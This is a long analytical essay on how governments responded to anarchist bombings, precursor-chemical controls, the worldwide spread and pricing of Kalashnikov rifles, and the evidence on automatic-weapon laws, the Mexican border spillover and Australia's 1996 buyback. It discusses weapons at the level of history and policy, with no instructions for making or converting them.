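The police delegates, however, held two private meetings and agreed to exchange more information. The conference also encouraged police forces to adopt the *portrait parlé*, a French system for describing faces so precisely that an officer could pick out a stranger. Learning it took 30 two-hour lessons. The conference also led to more extradition treaties that denied killers of heads of state the shelter other countries gave political offenders.

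Sir Howard Vincent, the British delegate who had started the police meetings, claimed that the conference prevented anarchist attacks for a year and a half. King Umberto's assassination came 19 months after the conference closed, so Vincent may only have measured the time until the next famous attack.

After the deaths of Umberto and McKinley, Germany and Russia pressed for a firmer agreement. Ten states from northern, central and eastern Europe signed the secret St Petersburg Protocol in March 1904, and Spain and Portugal joined in June. The signatories agreed on procedures for expelling anarchists, and each was to set up a central office to deal directly with the others' police.

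Anarchists had recently killed Italy's king and the American president, but both countries refused to sign. Italy feared that other countries would send thousands of anarchists home and that expulsion would become a form of extradition that Italian law did not allow. The American government wanted to stay out of European affairs, and the secretary of state disliked the Germans and Russians. The Senate also could not ratify a secret treaty in public session, and the country had no national police force to cooperate with the Europeans. Britain and France also stayed out. Jensen gives no specific reason for either, but both had blocked a similar Spanish proposal in 1893, and Britain had a long tradition of sheltering political refugees.

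The protocol had no obvious effect on the later violence. Russia and Spain signed it and had the worst anarchist violence in Europe over the next decade, while Britain, France and Italy refused and had much less. The countries with the most to fear had the most reason to join, so this does not show that the agreement was useless. Jensen also argues that Spain lost much of the benefit because its neighbour France and nearby Italy stayed out. But historians of the Russian secret police do not think the protocol played much part in the police's work, and Jensen concedes that research has found no case in which the Rome or St Petersburg agreements stopped an attack. He values them, along with the many two-country agreements of the 1890s, as part of a general improvement in European intelligence.

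### Repression in Spain, reform in Italy

On 7 June 1896 a bomb killed twelve people and injured more than sixty at a religious procession in Barcelona. According to *The Pre-1914 Anarchist “Lone Wolf” Terrorist and Governmental Responses* (Jensen, 2013), the police had no evidence of who had done it, so the Spanish government declared martial law and arrested more than 400 people, including republicans and critics of the Church. Guards in the Montjuich fortress tortured prisoners to get confessions. A secret military court condemned five anarchists to death, though almost certainly none of them was responsible. Many historians now believe the bomber was a Frenchman who escaped to Argentina.

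News of the torture spread abroad and turned the prisoners into martyrs. An Italian anarchist, Michele Angiolillo, saw the marks of torture on a released prisoner, and in August 1897 he went to Spain and killed the prime minister. The government had also broken up much of the Catalan labour movement, which had offered angry workers an alternative to throwing bombs.

Italy tried harsh repression in the 1890s, and Jensen sees Umberto's murder as the end of a cycle of crackdowns and revenge. Giovanni Giolitti, who dominated Italian politics from 1901 to 1914, took a different approach. In October 1902 a bomb at a seminary in Livorno killed a twelve-year-old boy and injured two other children. Giolitti told the local prefect to find the bombers "at whatever cost". The police arrested several suspects but released them when they produced alibis. As far as anyone knows, the police tortured nobody,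 and they never conclusively identified the bomber.

Giolitti also tried to take the glamour out of anarchist violence. After D'Alba shot at the king, Giolitti told parliament about D'Alba's robberies and his conviction for abusing his parents, but did not mention that D'Alba called himself an anarchist. Giolitti kept D'Alba's picture out of most newspapers and passed no special laws. An ordinary jury court sentenced D'Alba to 30 years, and nobody tried to avenge him. Meanwhile, Giolitti gave unions and strikers more freedom, and many anarchists put their energy into the labour movement. In France, too, anarchist violence declined as more anarchists turned to trade unionism.

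In Spain, anarchists tried to kill King Alfonso in 1905, 1906 and 1913, and killed another prime minister in 1912. Jensen concludes that good intelligence, cooperation between police forces and professional bodyguards could reduce anarchist terrorism, but that "heavy-handed repression only worsened it". He attributes the decline mostly to economic and social change and to governments playing down the threat.

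The contrast between Spain and Italy fits this verdict but doesn't prove it. Spain was poorer and developing more slowly, its police were worse, and its employers were more hostile to unions, so it might have had more violence under any policy. The Barcelona bomb also killed twelve times as many people as the Livorno bomb, which put the Spanish government under more pressure to be harsh. Giolitti expanded the police while he was making his reforms, so we cannot separate their effects.

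Repression did not always backfire, even in Spain. After Angiolillo killed the prime minister, anarchist terrorism there stopped for more than five years. Jensen attributes this partly to police repression, and also to an economic recovery, some laws that favoured workers and lighter sentences for the surviving prisoners. After the First World War, dictatorships in Russia, Italy and Spain ruthlessly crushed their anarchists, and Jensen observes that anarchists were often powerless to attack such states. Repression seems to backfire under governments like Spain's in the 1890s, which were brutal enough to create martyrs but could not suppress the news or stop the avengers.

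The American reaction to McKinley's murder suggests that publicity affects whether repression provokes revenge. Police rounded up anarchists and let mobs drive them out of several towns. Congress passed a law in 1903 to keep foreign anarchists out, but by 1919 it had led to the exclusion or expulsion of only about 50 people. The historian Eric Rauchway thinks the police probably tortured the assassin, Leon Czolgosz, but few people heard about it at the time and no anarchist took revenge.

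### Homemade explosives

Despite controls on dynamite, bombers could still make their own explosives from *precursor chemicals*, ingredients that also have ordinary uses. The National Academies' *History of High-Profile Bombing Attacks* (2018), an appendix to an American study of how to restrict these chemicals, lists 41 bombings and plots from 1970 to 2017. On a rough count, the attackers had mixed the main charge themselves in about 30 of them. Only one, the 2004 Madrid train attack, had dynamite as its main charge, and the bombers got it illegally from a mine in northern Spain.

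Some attackers were using homemade explosives before governments restricted commercial ones, so the restrictions do not fully explain the shift. The man in custody in Birmingham was making his own explosive before Parliament passed the 1883 act. The first bomb on the National Academies' list, at the University of Wisconsin in August 1970, had a homemade main charge and went off two months before Congress passed the first permanent federal controls. Even without controls, homemade explosives may have appealed to bombers because they could make very large amounts cheaply. Controls probably pushed more people to use them, but we cannot tell from the list how many, since it is a selection of well-known cases and does not record why the attackers used what they did.

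Attackers also didn't fully replace commercial and military explosives with homemade ones. Several of the homemade bombs on the list contained some of each kind, so controls on commercial and military explosives still hindered attackers. Making explosives takes time, space and some tacit knowledge, and it gives the police more chances to notice. The list labels eight of its entries as plots or as failed, disrupted or intercepted attacks, and all eight involved homemade main charges. This suggests that relying on homemade explosives may make plots more likely to fail or be caught, though attackers also failed to bring down aircraft with military-type explosives in 2001, 2009 and 2010.

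Governments have therefore tried to control the ingredients, which is harder than controlling dynamite because farmers, cleaners and hobbyists also buy them. Since September 2014 the European Union has restricted sales of several ingredients to the public and required shops to report suspicious purchases. According to the National Academies' list, attackers still used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017. Some member states had been slow to apply the rules, and the EU tightened them from 2021. The three attacks show that attackers could get around the original rules, but nobody can count how many others gave up because they could not buy the ingredients.

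Bomb sizes offer a little more evidence. Of the 28 bombings and plots on the list before 2008, 18 involved at least 1,000 pounds of explosive. Of the 13 from 2008 onwards, only the 2011 Oslo bombing did. Tighter control of bulk ingredients could explain the drop, in which case the controls reduced the harm even though people kept making bombs. But the attackers also changed. Organisations such as the IRA and al-Qaeda, which could hide a truckload of material, were behind many of the earlier bombs, while many of the later attackers worked alone or in small cells.

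The United States has done less to restrict sales to the public. From 2007 a federal programme set security rules for sites that held large amounts of dangerous chemicals, but Congress let it lapse in July 2023. Its effect on bombings is hard to judge because large homemade bombs were already rare in the country. The benefit of tips from sellers is clearer. In 2011 a chemical supplier reported a suspicious order from a student in Lubbock, Texas, and the FBI arrested him before he had built a bomb.

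The Oslo bomber, Anders Behring Breivik, got round this kind of check by registering a farming business, which let him buy tonnes of his main ingredient as an ordinary customer. Harcourt had assured Parliament in 1883 that any "decent and respectable person" could easily get a certificate for dynamite. A seller who checks only the paperwork will not be able to tell such a person from an attacker with no criminal record and a plausible business.

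## How did automatic weapons become cheap and common?

An automatic weapon keeps firing while the user holds down the trigger. In the 1920s, shops in most American states could sell one without checking any paperwork. John T. Thompson, a retired army officer, had designed his submachine gun for the trenches of the First World War. It arrived too late, so from 1921 the manufacturer offered it to police forces, companies and private buyers.

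The Thompson submachine gun quickly became notorious, but it never became common. In June 1921 American customs officers seized nearly 500 Thompsons from a ship due to carry them to the Irish Republican Army, and in 1929 gangsters used Thompsons to murder seven men in a Chicago garage. The gun cost around $200, about half the price of a new Ford, and its manufacturer still had some of the first 15,000 in stock when the Second World War began. Congress put a heavy tax on such weapons in 1934, but by then sales had been poor for more than a decade. The gun also had a short range. The New Atlantis' *The World's Most Popular Gun* explains that submachine guns fired weak pistol cartridges from short barrels, so few were deadly beyond 200 yards.

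Automatic weapons became common around the world only after governments started making them by the million and giving them away.

### From Soviet secret to worldwide production

The Kalashnikov, or AK-47, is an *assault rifle*. Its cartridge is stronger than a pistol's but weaker than a traditional army rifle's, so a soldier can fire the gun in bursts and still hit someone a few hundred yards away. According to Brown's summary of Cronin in Law and colleagues, Stalin believed the rifle gave his army a clear advantage, and he kept it even from his allies. The Soviet Union helped arm North Korea for the Korean War but sent it no Kalashnikovs. The secret came out in 1956, when Soviet troops put down an uprising in Hungary and newspapers around the world printed a photograph of a Hungarian rebel holding the new rifle.

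Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, used the rifle to win friends abroad. The rouble was worthless outside the Soviet Union, but other governments wanted rifles, so the Soviets could use them almost as a currency. Within a few years China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making their own. Yugoslavia reverse engineered the rifle without Soviet help. Kahaner (2007), in *AK-47*, a popular history of the weapon, counts more than 20 countries making it, with China the largest producer.

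The Soviet economy also produced far more rifles than a commercial manufacturer would have. The journalist C. J. Chivers, who wrote another history of the rifle, made this point in a talk summarised in the Modern War Institute's *World's Greatest Weapon of Mass Effect* (2014). Soviet factories did not adjust their output to demand, and the government handed out guns to reward its allies and court new ones.

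Nobody knows how many Kalashnikovs exist. *What Price the Kalashnikov?*, a 2007 study by the Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, gives the usual estimates as 50 to 100 million, out of perhaps 875 million firearms worldwide. Cronin estimates that there are five to ten times as many Kalashnikovs as American M-16s, the next most common family of rifles.

The Kalashnikov was cheap, tough and simple enough for a child to fire, but other assault rifles were almost as simple and did not spread nearly as far. The Small Arms Survey suggests that the Kalashnikov gained an early lead because nobody had to pay for the design rights and because the Soviet Union gave large numbers to friendly governments and rebels. Once armies had the rifles, spare parts and training, switching to another gun was expensive. If this is right, the design mattered less than who distributed it. The History News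 Network's *AK 47* (2006) makes a similar point against Kahaner, who in its view assumes that nobody else would have designed a comparable weapon.

Governments supplied the Kalashnikov to groups they supported, and it then spread to groups nobody had meant to arm. It proved effective against American troops in Vietnam. In 1972 Palestinian hostage-takers carried Kalashnikovs over the fence of the Olympic Village in Munich. The Tampa Bay Times treats this as the moment when the rifle stopped being a tool of the state. But states kept supplying it to fighters they did not control. In the 1980s the CIA bought Chinese and Egyptian copies for Afghan rebels, who used them against the Soviet army, which had developed the rifle.

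Rifles also last for decades, while dynamite is used up when it explodes. When a war ends, dealers buy up the guns and move them to the next war. Chivers writes that "the nations that made them lost custody of them, and then control" (quoted in the Taipei Times, 2010). Private dealers and smugglers have moved a great many Kalashnikovs, but nearly all of those guns came from state factories, and most had been in a government's armoury.

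### Looted arsenals

The biggest sudden losses of government weapons have come when a state collapsed. In early 1997, fraudulent investment schemes in Albania failed and wiped out many families' savings. Soldiers and police deserted during the riots that followed, and crowds emptied the army's depots. Most estimates put the loss at more than half a million weapons, or about one for every six Albanians, along with large amounts of ammunition. Many people kept the guns at home. Others sold them across the border to the Kosovo Liberation Army, which was preparing to fight Serbian rule and was at war by 1998.

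Looters took firearms and portable missiles from Libya's arsenals in 2011, during the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi. The government that would have kept the records had fallen, so no reliable count of the losses exists, but published guesses run to several hundred thousand firearms. In 2013 United Nations investigators reported proven or suspected transfers of Libyan weapons involving more than twelve countries, including Mali, Syria and Egypt. Tuareg fighters who had served Gaddafi drove home to northern Mali with their weapons and began a rebellion in January 2012. They captured more weapons from Mali's army, so only part of their arsenal came from Libya.

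Neither case shows how many people died because of the looting. Before the looting, Albanians in Kosovo and Tuareg in Mali already had serious grievances and had rebelled or organised against their governments. The looted weapons probably made it easier for them to fight when they did and to field more men.

The effect on prices is clearest in Iraq. Before the American-led invasion of 2003, a Kalashnikov cost between $80 and $150 there, according to the Small Arms Survey. Saddam Hussein's government had left caches of rifles around the country for citizens to use against the invaders, but people looted the caches and hoarded and sold the rifles instead, and the price fell to between $50 and $80. By 2006 a basic model cost $400 to $800, because Iraqis were buying rifles for protection, crime and war while foreign troops limited supplies from neighbouring countries.

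### Killicoat's study of rifle prices

Black-market sales leave few records, but buyers and reporters mention prices. The economist Phillip Killicoat used these prices to study the trade statistically in two 2007 publications, the Small Arms Survey chapter and a World Bank paper, *Weaponomics*.

Killicoat looked for the price that someone outside government would pay for a Kalashnikov in each country, in four five-year periods from 1986 to 2005, and found 326 prices from 115 countries. More than half came from a Norwegian archive of over 9,000 documents on the illegal arms trade, and most of the rest from earlier research, an American government agency and a journalist who followed arms dealers. Most of the guns were second-hand.

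The average price of a Kalashnikov was $156 in Africa, $303 in the former Soviet Union and eastern Europe, $520 in the Americas, $631 in Asia, $869 in the Middle East and $927 in western Europe. The lowest price was $12, in Angola in the early 1990s, and the highest was $6,000, in Japan. Kahaner's well-known claim that a Kalashnikov can cost less than a live chicken may therefore have been true in a few places, but the usual price was much higher.

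To explain the differences, Killicoat used a simple model of supply and demand. Demand falls as the price (P) goes up, and rises with buyers' income (I) and their motivation to own a gun (M). Supply rises with the price, and falls with the strictness of regulation (R) and the other costs of getting guns to market (S). The lower-case letters are fixed positive numbers that give the strength of each effect:

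demand = −a − bP + cI + dM

supply = e + fP − gR − hS

The market settles at the price where the two are equal. Solving for that price gives:

P = (cI + dM + gR + hS − a − e) / (b + f)

Guns should cost more where people are richer or keener to buy them, where the state enforces its laws, and where transport is expensive. Killicoat had no figures for the number of guns sold, so he could estimate only the equation for price. A high price may therefore reflect effective policing or, as in Iraq, strong demand.

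Most of the factors are also impossible to measure directly, so the study uses stand-ins for them:

| Factor | Stand-in | Link with the price |
|---|---|---|
| Income | National income per person | Higher, but weak |
| Motivation | Murder rate, share of young men, economic growth, start of a civil war | None found |
| Regulation | World Bank score for the quality of government | Higher |
| Porous borders | Whether the country is in Africa | Lower |
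| Neighbours' armies | Average military spending next door, as a share of national income | Lower |
| Guns left from past wars | Battle deaths since 1960, with older wars counting for less | Lower |
| Transport | Distance from Moscow | Higher |
| Soviet collapse | Whether the price dates from 1991–95 | None found |

Guns tended to be cheaper in countries whose neighbours spent more on their militaries. This is one of the most consistent findings, and it supports the view that states did most to spread the weapons. The Small Arms Survey describes two possible explanations. A government may arm rebels across the border to weaken a rival, or corrupt soldiers may sell guns and rebels may raid the armouries. A country's own military spending had no clear effect on prices.

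The evidence that porous borders make guns cheaper is weaker than it sounds. Nobody had measured how porous borders were, so the study compared African countries with the rest, on the grounds that African countries have more neighbours (3.4 on average, against 2.1) and less control over their borders. Guns were much cheaper in Africa even after allowing for income, government and past wars. The difference is about $200 in the chapter's text, but between $290 and $395 in its statistical tables. Porous borders may well be the main reason, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of anything else that sets African countries apart.

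Killicoat concludes that the Soviet collapse affected rifle prices less than people generally believe. Films and newspapers had described a flood of ex-Soviet weapons reaching the world market, but the worldwide average price was $402 in 1986–90 and $393 in 1991–95. The price rose in four of the seven countries in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union with prices for both periods. Killicoat's explanation is that Cold War allies had been reselling their rifles all along, so the market was already well supplied.

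The collapse may still have had an effect. The study's estimate is a fall of about $41, with a margin of error from a slight rise to a fall of around $100. There is only one earlier period for comparison, and it has the fewest prices. Five-year periods can also hide a sudden change. In Albania the recorded price was $50 in 1991–95 and $150 in 1996–2000, so guns seem to have become more expensive in the same period that crowds emptied the armouries. But the later price could come from any point in those five years, including before the looting.

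The chapter calls its prices independent, but India and Bangladesh have exactly the same price in three consecutive periods, and Singapore and Brunei in all four. One report seems to have sometimes supplied the figure for several countries. The model also explains less than a fifth of the variation in prices. How well a state controls its territory and how many guns are nearby both seem to affect the price, but I would trust that broad pattern more than any particular number.

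Killicoat also found that cheap guns make civil war more likely, even after statistical checks for the possibility that wars were making the guns cheap. But the effect was small. A 10 percent rise in the price of guns went with a fall of about 0.5 percent in the risk of war, roughly the reduction a country would get from a 0.5 percent rise in income per person.

### The figure of 250,000 deaths a year

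Cronin writes in Law and colleagues that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people every year, citing Kahaner's book and his November 2006 *Washington Post* article. The Globalist's *20 Facts About Mikhail Kalashnikov's AK-47* repeats the figure and credits Kahaner. The American Prospect's *Accept No Substitute* (2006) reprints the relevant passage of the article, which says the rifle is responsible for "about a quarter-million deaths every year" and gives no source. Kahaner's own list of facts about the rifle includes no death toll. Campaigners at the time often said that small arms of every kind killed half a million people a year, so the number may have begun as half of that, but this is a guess.

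The figure of 250,000 deaths a year is almost certainly too high. The NZ Herald reports that small arms of all kinds kill between 20,000 and 100,000 people a year in the world's conflicts. Even if Kalashnikovs caused 100,000 of those deaths, they would have to cause another 150,000 outside war, presumably through crime. *How Many Global Deaths from Arms?* (2010) discusses a 2008 estimate that armed violence killed 740,000 people a year, including about 490,000 homicides by any method. The estimate came from a group that was set up to promote a treaty on the arms trade and so had no reason to undercount. Kalashnikovs would have to account for nearly a third of those homicides, but most people who commit murder with a gun use a pistol.

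Chivers cites a UN report on 49 large wars of the 1990s, which found that fighters relied mainly on small arms in all but three. The report put the dead at 4 million, but that total includes deaths from all causes, not just small arms. In Rwanda, for instance, many of the killers used machetes.

A campaign against the arms trade said only that the rifle killed "many thousands" a year, according to Amnesty International's *AK-47*, although the campaign had every reason to stress the harm. Nobody has counted the deaths, but tens of thousands in a typical year of the 2000s is more plausible than 250,000. That would still be far more people than terrorists ever killed with dynamite.

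### Did the rifle help rebels win?

Cronin also argues that the Kalashnikov helped rebels win more often. According to Brown, she writes in her book that rebels won 34.9 percent of the time between 1900 and 1949 and 55 percent after 1950. Cronin says the rifle was not the only cause but thinks other scholars have overlooked its role.

The figures probably come from the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft. His 2005 book, *How the Weak Win Wars*, gives the same 34.9 percent for the same years, and 51.2 percent for 1950–99. His 2001 article of the same title uses the database that Cronin cites. But these figures are for the weaker side in very unequal wars, where the stronger side had at least five times the power, measured by population and troops. The weaker side was sometimes a rebel movement and sometimes a small country. The article also counts a stalemate or a war still going on as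 a loss for the stronger side, so the weaker side did not win all the wars counted as its victories.

| Period | Wars | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 51.2% |

The weaker side had been winning wars more often for a century before anyone outside the Soviet army had a Kalashnikov, and the rise after 1950 was only slightly bigger than the one before it. The numbers are also small. The weaker side won 15 of 43 wars (34.9 percent) in the period before 1950 and 22 of 43 (51.2 percent) in the period after. If the real odds had not changed, a gap of seven or more wars would appear by chance about one time in eight.

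Better weapons could still have contributed to the longer trend. Arreguín-Toft describes how both sides in the Second World War shipped semi-automatic rifles, machine guns, mortars and grenades to Asia and Africa. After the war, the returning colonial powers faced local soldiers who still had these weapons and knew how to use them. His argument is about modern weapons in general, and most of the ones shipped were older than the Kalashnikov.

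Arreguín-Toft attributes the weaker side's growing success to strategy. When both sides fought in the same way, for example in open battle, the stronger side won 76 percent of the time. When one side fought openly and the other avoided battle, as guerrillas do, the weaker side won 63 percent of the time. These mismatched wars became more common after Mao Zedong's victory in China gave other movements a model, but their share of all wars rose only from 5.9 percent in the early nineteenth century to 22.2 percent after 1950. By these figures, the change in strategy would account for only about 6 points of the nearly 40-point rise in the weaker side's success rate.

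Decolonisation is another possible explanation. After 1945, many of the unequal wars were between European empires and independence movements. The world war had left the empires poor and tired, and they could withdraw if the fighting became too hard to sustain, while the people they ruled had nowhere else to go. A government fighting rebels in its own capital can't withdraw either. Arreguín-Toft accepts that colonial wars may be a special case.

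In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Lyall and Wilson studied 286 insurgencies since 1800 and found that states were more likely to lose if their forces relied heavily on vehicles. They argue that nineteenth-century soldiers got to know local people by marching through villages and living off the land, while soldiers in armoured vehicles meet few local people and find it harder to tell insurgents from civilians. States also did worse when they were foreign occupiers and when the insurgents had outside support.

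In a later study comparing American and British units in Iraq, Van Wie argues that how commanders use their forces matters as well as how many vehicles they have. Mechanisation also cannot explain why weaker sides were already doing better before 1900. And it may partly be a response to the spread of rifles, since one reason to put soldiers in armoured vehicles is to protect them from automatic weapons.

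Foreign backing is the hardest of these explanations to separate from the Kalashnikov, because the governments that sent the rifles usually sent money, training and advisers too. Charles Taylor's men crossed into Liberia in December 1989, and he became president through an election in 1997, after more than seven years of war. Kahaner uses Taylor as his favourite example of the rifle's power, and says he stormed the presidential palace in 1989 with 100 men armed mainly with AK-47s, but Taylor's men never took the palace by force. The rifles certainly mattered in that war, but so did the help Taylor had from Libya, Burkina Faso and Ivory Coast.

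Outside support for rebels could also provoke governments to mobilise against them. *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars*, a 2025 study, finds that Marxist rebels, many of whom got Soviet help, faced equally powerful mobilisation by the governments they fought.

Rebels tend to lose the kind of war in which rifles matter most. Balcells and Kalyvas (2017), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, compared civil wars by how the two sides fought. Governments usually won irregular wars, where lightly armed rebels hide and ambush. Rebels did better in conventional wars, where armies fight along front lines with heavy weapons. Irregular wars also lasted significantly longer and involved more violence against civilians. Cheap rifles may therefore have caused more deaths by keeping weak rebel movements fighting than by helping them win.

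## Which controls on automatic weapons worked?

Governments have tried to keep automatic weapons scarce by taxing or banning them and, where they were already widespread, by collecting them. The United States had the easiest start, because few civilians there owned machine guns when its controls began.

### The National Firearms Act of 1934

The National Firearms Act covered machine guns, silencers, and short-barreled rifles and shotguns. People had to register these weapons with the Treasury and pay a tax when they made or transferred one, according to ATF's *National Firearms Act*, a short history by the federal agency that enforces American gun laws. Congress used its power to tax, but its real aim was to discourage or end sales. The tax on most of these weapons was $200, about $4,500 in 2023 money. That was the average price of a machine gun at the time, according to the Congressional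 Research Service's *The National Firearms Act and P.L. 119-21* (2025), so the tax doubled what a typical buyer paid. Buyers today must also submit fingerprints and photographs, pass a background check and wait for approval before collecting the gun.

The registration rule had a legal flaw. People who registered a gun they held illegally were in effect confessing to a crime, because the Treasury could pass their details to state prosecutors. In 1968 the Supreme Court ruled that this violated the right not to incriminate oneself, and ATF says the ruling made the act "virtually unenforceable". Congress fixed the flaw the same year by barring prosecutors from using the details in this way. It also removed the procedure for registering guns people already possessed, so an unregistered machine gun in private hands can no longer be made legal.

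Congress never raised the $200 tax on machine guns, so inflation has made it much easier to afford. Machine guns are scarce today mainly because a 1986 law limited civilians to those already lawfully owned on 19 May that year. There are about 175,000 of these.

Owners of registered machine guns seem to commit very few crimes with them. *Repeal the 1986 Machine Gun Ban* (B.J., 2012), a petition on the White House website, said that there had been two such crimes since 1934 and that a registered gun often cost more than $10,000. The petitioner wanted the ban repealed and gave no source for the count, so it may well be too low. But gun control groups would have a strong reason to publicise other cases, and they have not cited many.

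This record does not show how many crimes the act prevented. Someone willing to pay the tax, give fingerprints and wait for approval is unlikely to be planning a robbery, so registered guns would rarely be used in crimes even if criminals had plenty of unregistered ones. The weapons criminals used are better evidence. Early drafts of the act covered pistols as strictly as machine guns, but Congress removed pistols, and they remained the usual weapon in American gun murders. Automatic fire was rare until recently, even in cities with a lot of gun crime. Criminals liked pistols before 1934 too, because they are easy to hide, so the controls may not explain all of the difference. But many gangs could have afforded automatic weapons, and the controls are the most likely reason that so few had them.

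The act now covers much less in practice. From January 2026 Congress cut the tax to zero for everything except machine guns and "destructive devices" such as grenades. Gun rights groups argued in court that registration rested on the power to tax and was invalid without a tax. In August a Texas judge struck down the registration rules for the untaxed weapons. On 9 October the Justice Department stopped enforcing those rules except in about 15 states whose own laws depend on the federal process, according to Richer (2026), in *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*. Machine guns must still be registered and are still taxed.

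### Conversion devices

A semi-automatic gun fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. A conversion device is a small part that makes such a gun fire automatically. The best-known type, the "Glock switch", fits a common make of pistol. Federal law treats the device itself as a machine gun, so possessing an unregistered one is already a crime.

ATF reported in January 2025 that recoveries of machine gun conversion devices in crimes rose by 784 percent between 2019 and 2023. *New ATF Data Shows Surge in Ghost Guns, Switches and Silencers*, published on Smoking Gun, a website run by the gun control group Everytown, gives the totals. Police recovered 11,088 devices over the five years, including 5,816 in 2023. Given the 784 percent rise, the 2023 count implies about 660 in 2019.

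Some of the increase may come from better counting, because ATF added a separate category for the devices to its tracing system only in 2023, as CBS News reported. An earlier ATF figure that Everytown quotes, 5,454 devices for 2017 to 2021, is also hard to reconcile with the later one. If both came from the same count, police would have recovered more devices in 2017 and 2018 together than in all of 2022, when the problem was supposedly several times worse. The two figures probably measure different things. The rise is real, but these figures don't reliably show its exact size.

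The Justice Department set up a task force in September 2024 on devices that convert guns to automatic fire, such as Glock switches, but prosecutors still find many of them. Federal prosecutors in southern Ohio filed at least nine cases in three months, according to *Alleged Cincinnati firearms trafficker charged with selling Glock switches to gang members* (Steffen, 2026).

The 1934 act worked well for factory-made machine guns, which were expensive and came from a few companies. A conversion device is cheap, and people can order one from abroad or make one at home. The rest of the weapon is an ordinary pistol, and Americans legally own tens of millions of them. In October 2025 California passed a law to stop dealers selling pistols that are easy to convert, but the law doesn't cover pistols people already own.

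### Mexico after the American assault weapons ban

The best evidence that the supply of guns affects the number of killings comes from semi-automatic rifles. In September 1994 the United States banned the manufacture and sale of 19 named semi-automatic guns, including civilian versions of the Kalashnikov, along with others that had certain military features. The law had a ten-year limit and lapsed in September 2004. California kept its own ban, while Texas, Arizona and New Mexico had none.

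Dube, Dube and García-Ponce (2013), in *Cross-Border Spillover*, used this difference to study Mexico. Rifles had suddenly become easier to buy across the border from some Mexican towns but not from others. The date of the change had been fixed ten years earlier, so it had nothing to do with crime in Mexico. Mexico has a single legal gun shop, run by the defence ministry, whereas the four American border states had 7,240 licensed dealers in 2010. Smugglers drive the guns across one to three at a time, and their costs and risks rise with distance. Towns near the Texas, Arizona and New Mexico crossings should therefore have received more of the new rifles.

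The study covered 106 municipalities within 100 miles of a border crossing, from 2002 to 2006. In simplified form, its main model is:

log(expected homicides) = town + year + θ × (closeness to a crossing outside California, after 2004) + γ × (closeness to any crossing, after 2004) + controls + log(population)

The "town" term controls for places that were always more violent, the "year" term for changes that affected every town, and the γ term for violence getting worse along the whole border. The θ term then measures the extra rise in violence near the three states where the rifles had become legal.

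After controlling for income, migration and the drug trade, the researchers estimated θ at 4.69, with distance measured in thousands of miles. Being 100 miles closer to a crossing therefore added 0.469 to the logarithm of homicides, a rise of about 60 percent. For the average town, 57 miles from a crossing, they estimated a rise of 26 percent. The towns together had 1,153 homicides a year after the ban lapsed, so about 238 of them were due to the change.

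Several other results suggest that the rifles were the cause. Nearly all the extra deaths were gun homicides, and accidents, suicides and killings without guns did not show the same pattern. Homicides rose within three months of the ban's end. The Mexican army also seized more rifles near the three states, while its handgun seizures did not clearly increase.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The study's margin of error runs from about 12 percent to 128 percent more homicides for the same 100 miles. Only three of the 38 municipalities on the border adjoin California, so there are few places to compare with the rest. Drug cartels were also fighting over Nuevo Laredo, on the Texas border, in the same years. But the result held when the researchers left out the towns nearest each of the three states in turn, so one local war is unlikely to explain all of it. The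 rifles were semi-automatic, so the study doesn't show what a new supply of fully automatic ones would have done.

The effect also depended on local politics, because the same supply of guns did much more harm where criminals were already fighting each other. For decades one party had run most Mexican towns, and its mayors took bribes to let particular cartels operate. Competitive elections upset these arrangements, and rival cartels fought over the territory. Dube and colleagues estimate that the end of the ban would have caused 118 extra deaths a year if every town had had average party competition, and 444 if every town had been one standard deviation more competitive.

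When the American ban began in 1994, homicides in the Mexican towns did not measurably fall. The researchers think this was partly because Mexican politics was calmer then, and partly because guns last a long time, so cutting off new ones hardly changes the number in circulation at first. The test was also weak, because its margin of error included a fall of about a third over the same 100 miles. The researchers warn that bringing back the ban might not reduce crime quickly, because Mexico now has a stockpile of guns.

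### Australia's buyback

In April 1996 a gunman with semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks Australia's federal and state governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and to license owners and register guns nationwide. Owners could not legally keep the banned guns, and the government then bought about 650,000 guns from the public, perhaps a fifth of all the guns in Australia.

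Gun deaths fell after Australia's buyback, but they had been falling since the 1980s, and researchers disagree about how much the buyback added. Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran extended the earlier trend and found that gun murders were no lower than projected. Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill compared the states and found that gun suicides fell most where the government had bought the most guns per person. They estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80 percent, with no clear rise in suicides by other methods. Their estimate for gun murders was similar but far less precise. Australia had fewer than 100 gun murders in most years, so even a large effect would be hard to detect.

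Mass shootings give the buyback's supporters a simpler argument. Australia had 13 shootings that killed at least five victims each in the 18 years up to 1996, and no more until a man killed six members of his family in 2018. Sceptics pointed out that New Zealand had kept semi-automatic rifles legal and had also gone without a mass shooting since 1997. Then in 2019 an Australian living in New Zealand killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch with semi-automatic guns he had bought there legally. One attack can't settle the dispute, but it badly weakened the sceptics' best comparison. Such attacks also remained possible under Australia's rules, and in December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney with guns that one of them owned legally.

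The buyback probably did save lives, mostly by preventing suicides. The evidence that it reduced ordinary murders is weak.

### Collecting guns after a war

In countries where looting or war has left military rifles in many homes, governments usually can't force people to give them up, so various groups have offered something in return. Albania tried this after crowds emptied its armouries in 1997. In the district of Gramsh, a United Nations programme paid for roads and other public works instead of giving cash to individuals, and collected about 6,000 weapons. A programme run by churches in Mozambique gave people bicycles, sewing machines and tools for their guns, which were then scrapped. In El Salvador, a group of business people offered shopping vouchers.

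| Programme | Guns collected | Rough share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | 650,000 | A fifth of all guns |
| Albania, 1997 to the mid-2000s | Over 200,000 | Two-fifths of those looted |
| El Salvador, 1996–99 | Just under 10,000 | A few percent of all guns |

El Salvador's programme was too small to make much difference, and the country's murder rate stayed among the highest in the world. In Albania, murders fell steeply after 1997, but the government was also regaining control of the country, which probably mattered more than its programme. People could also give up their guns more safely once the police had returned.

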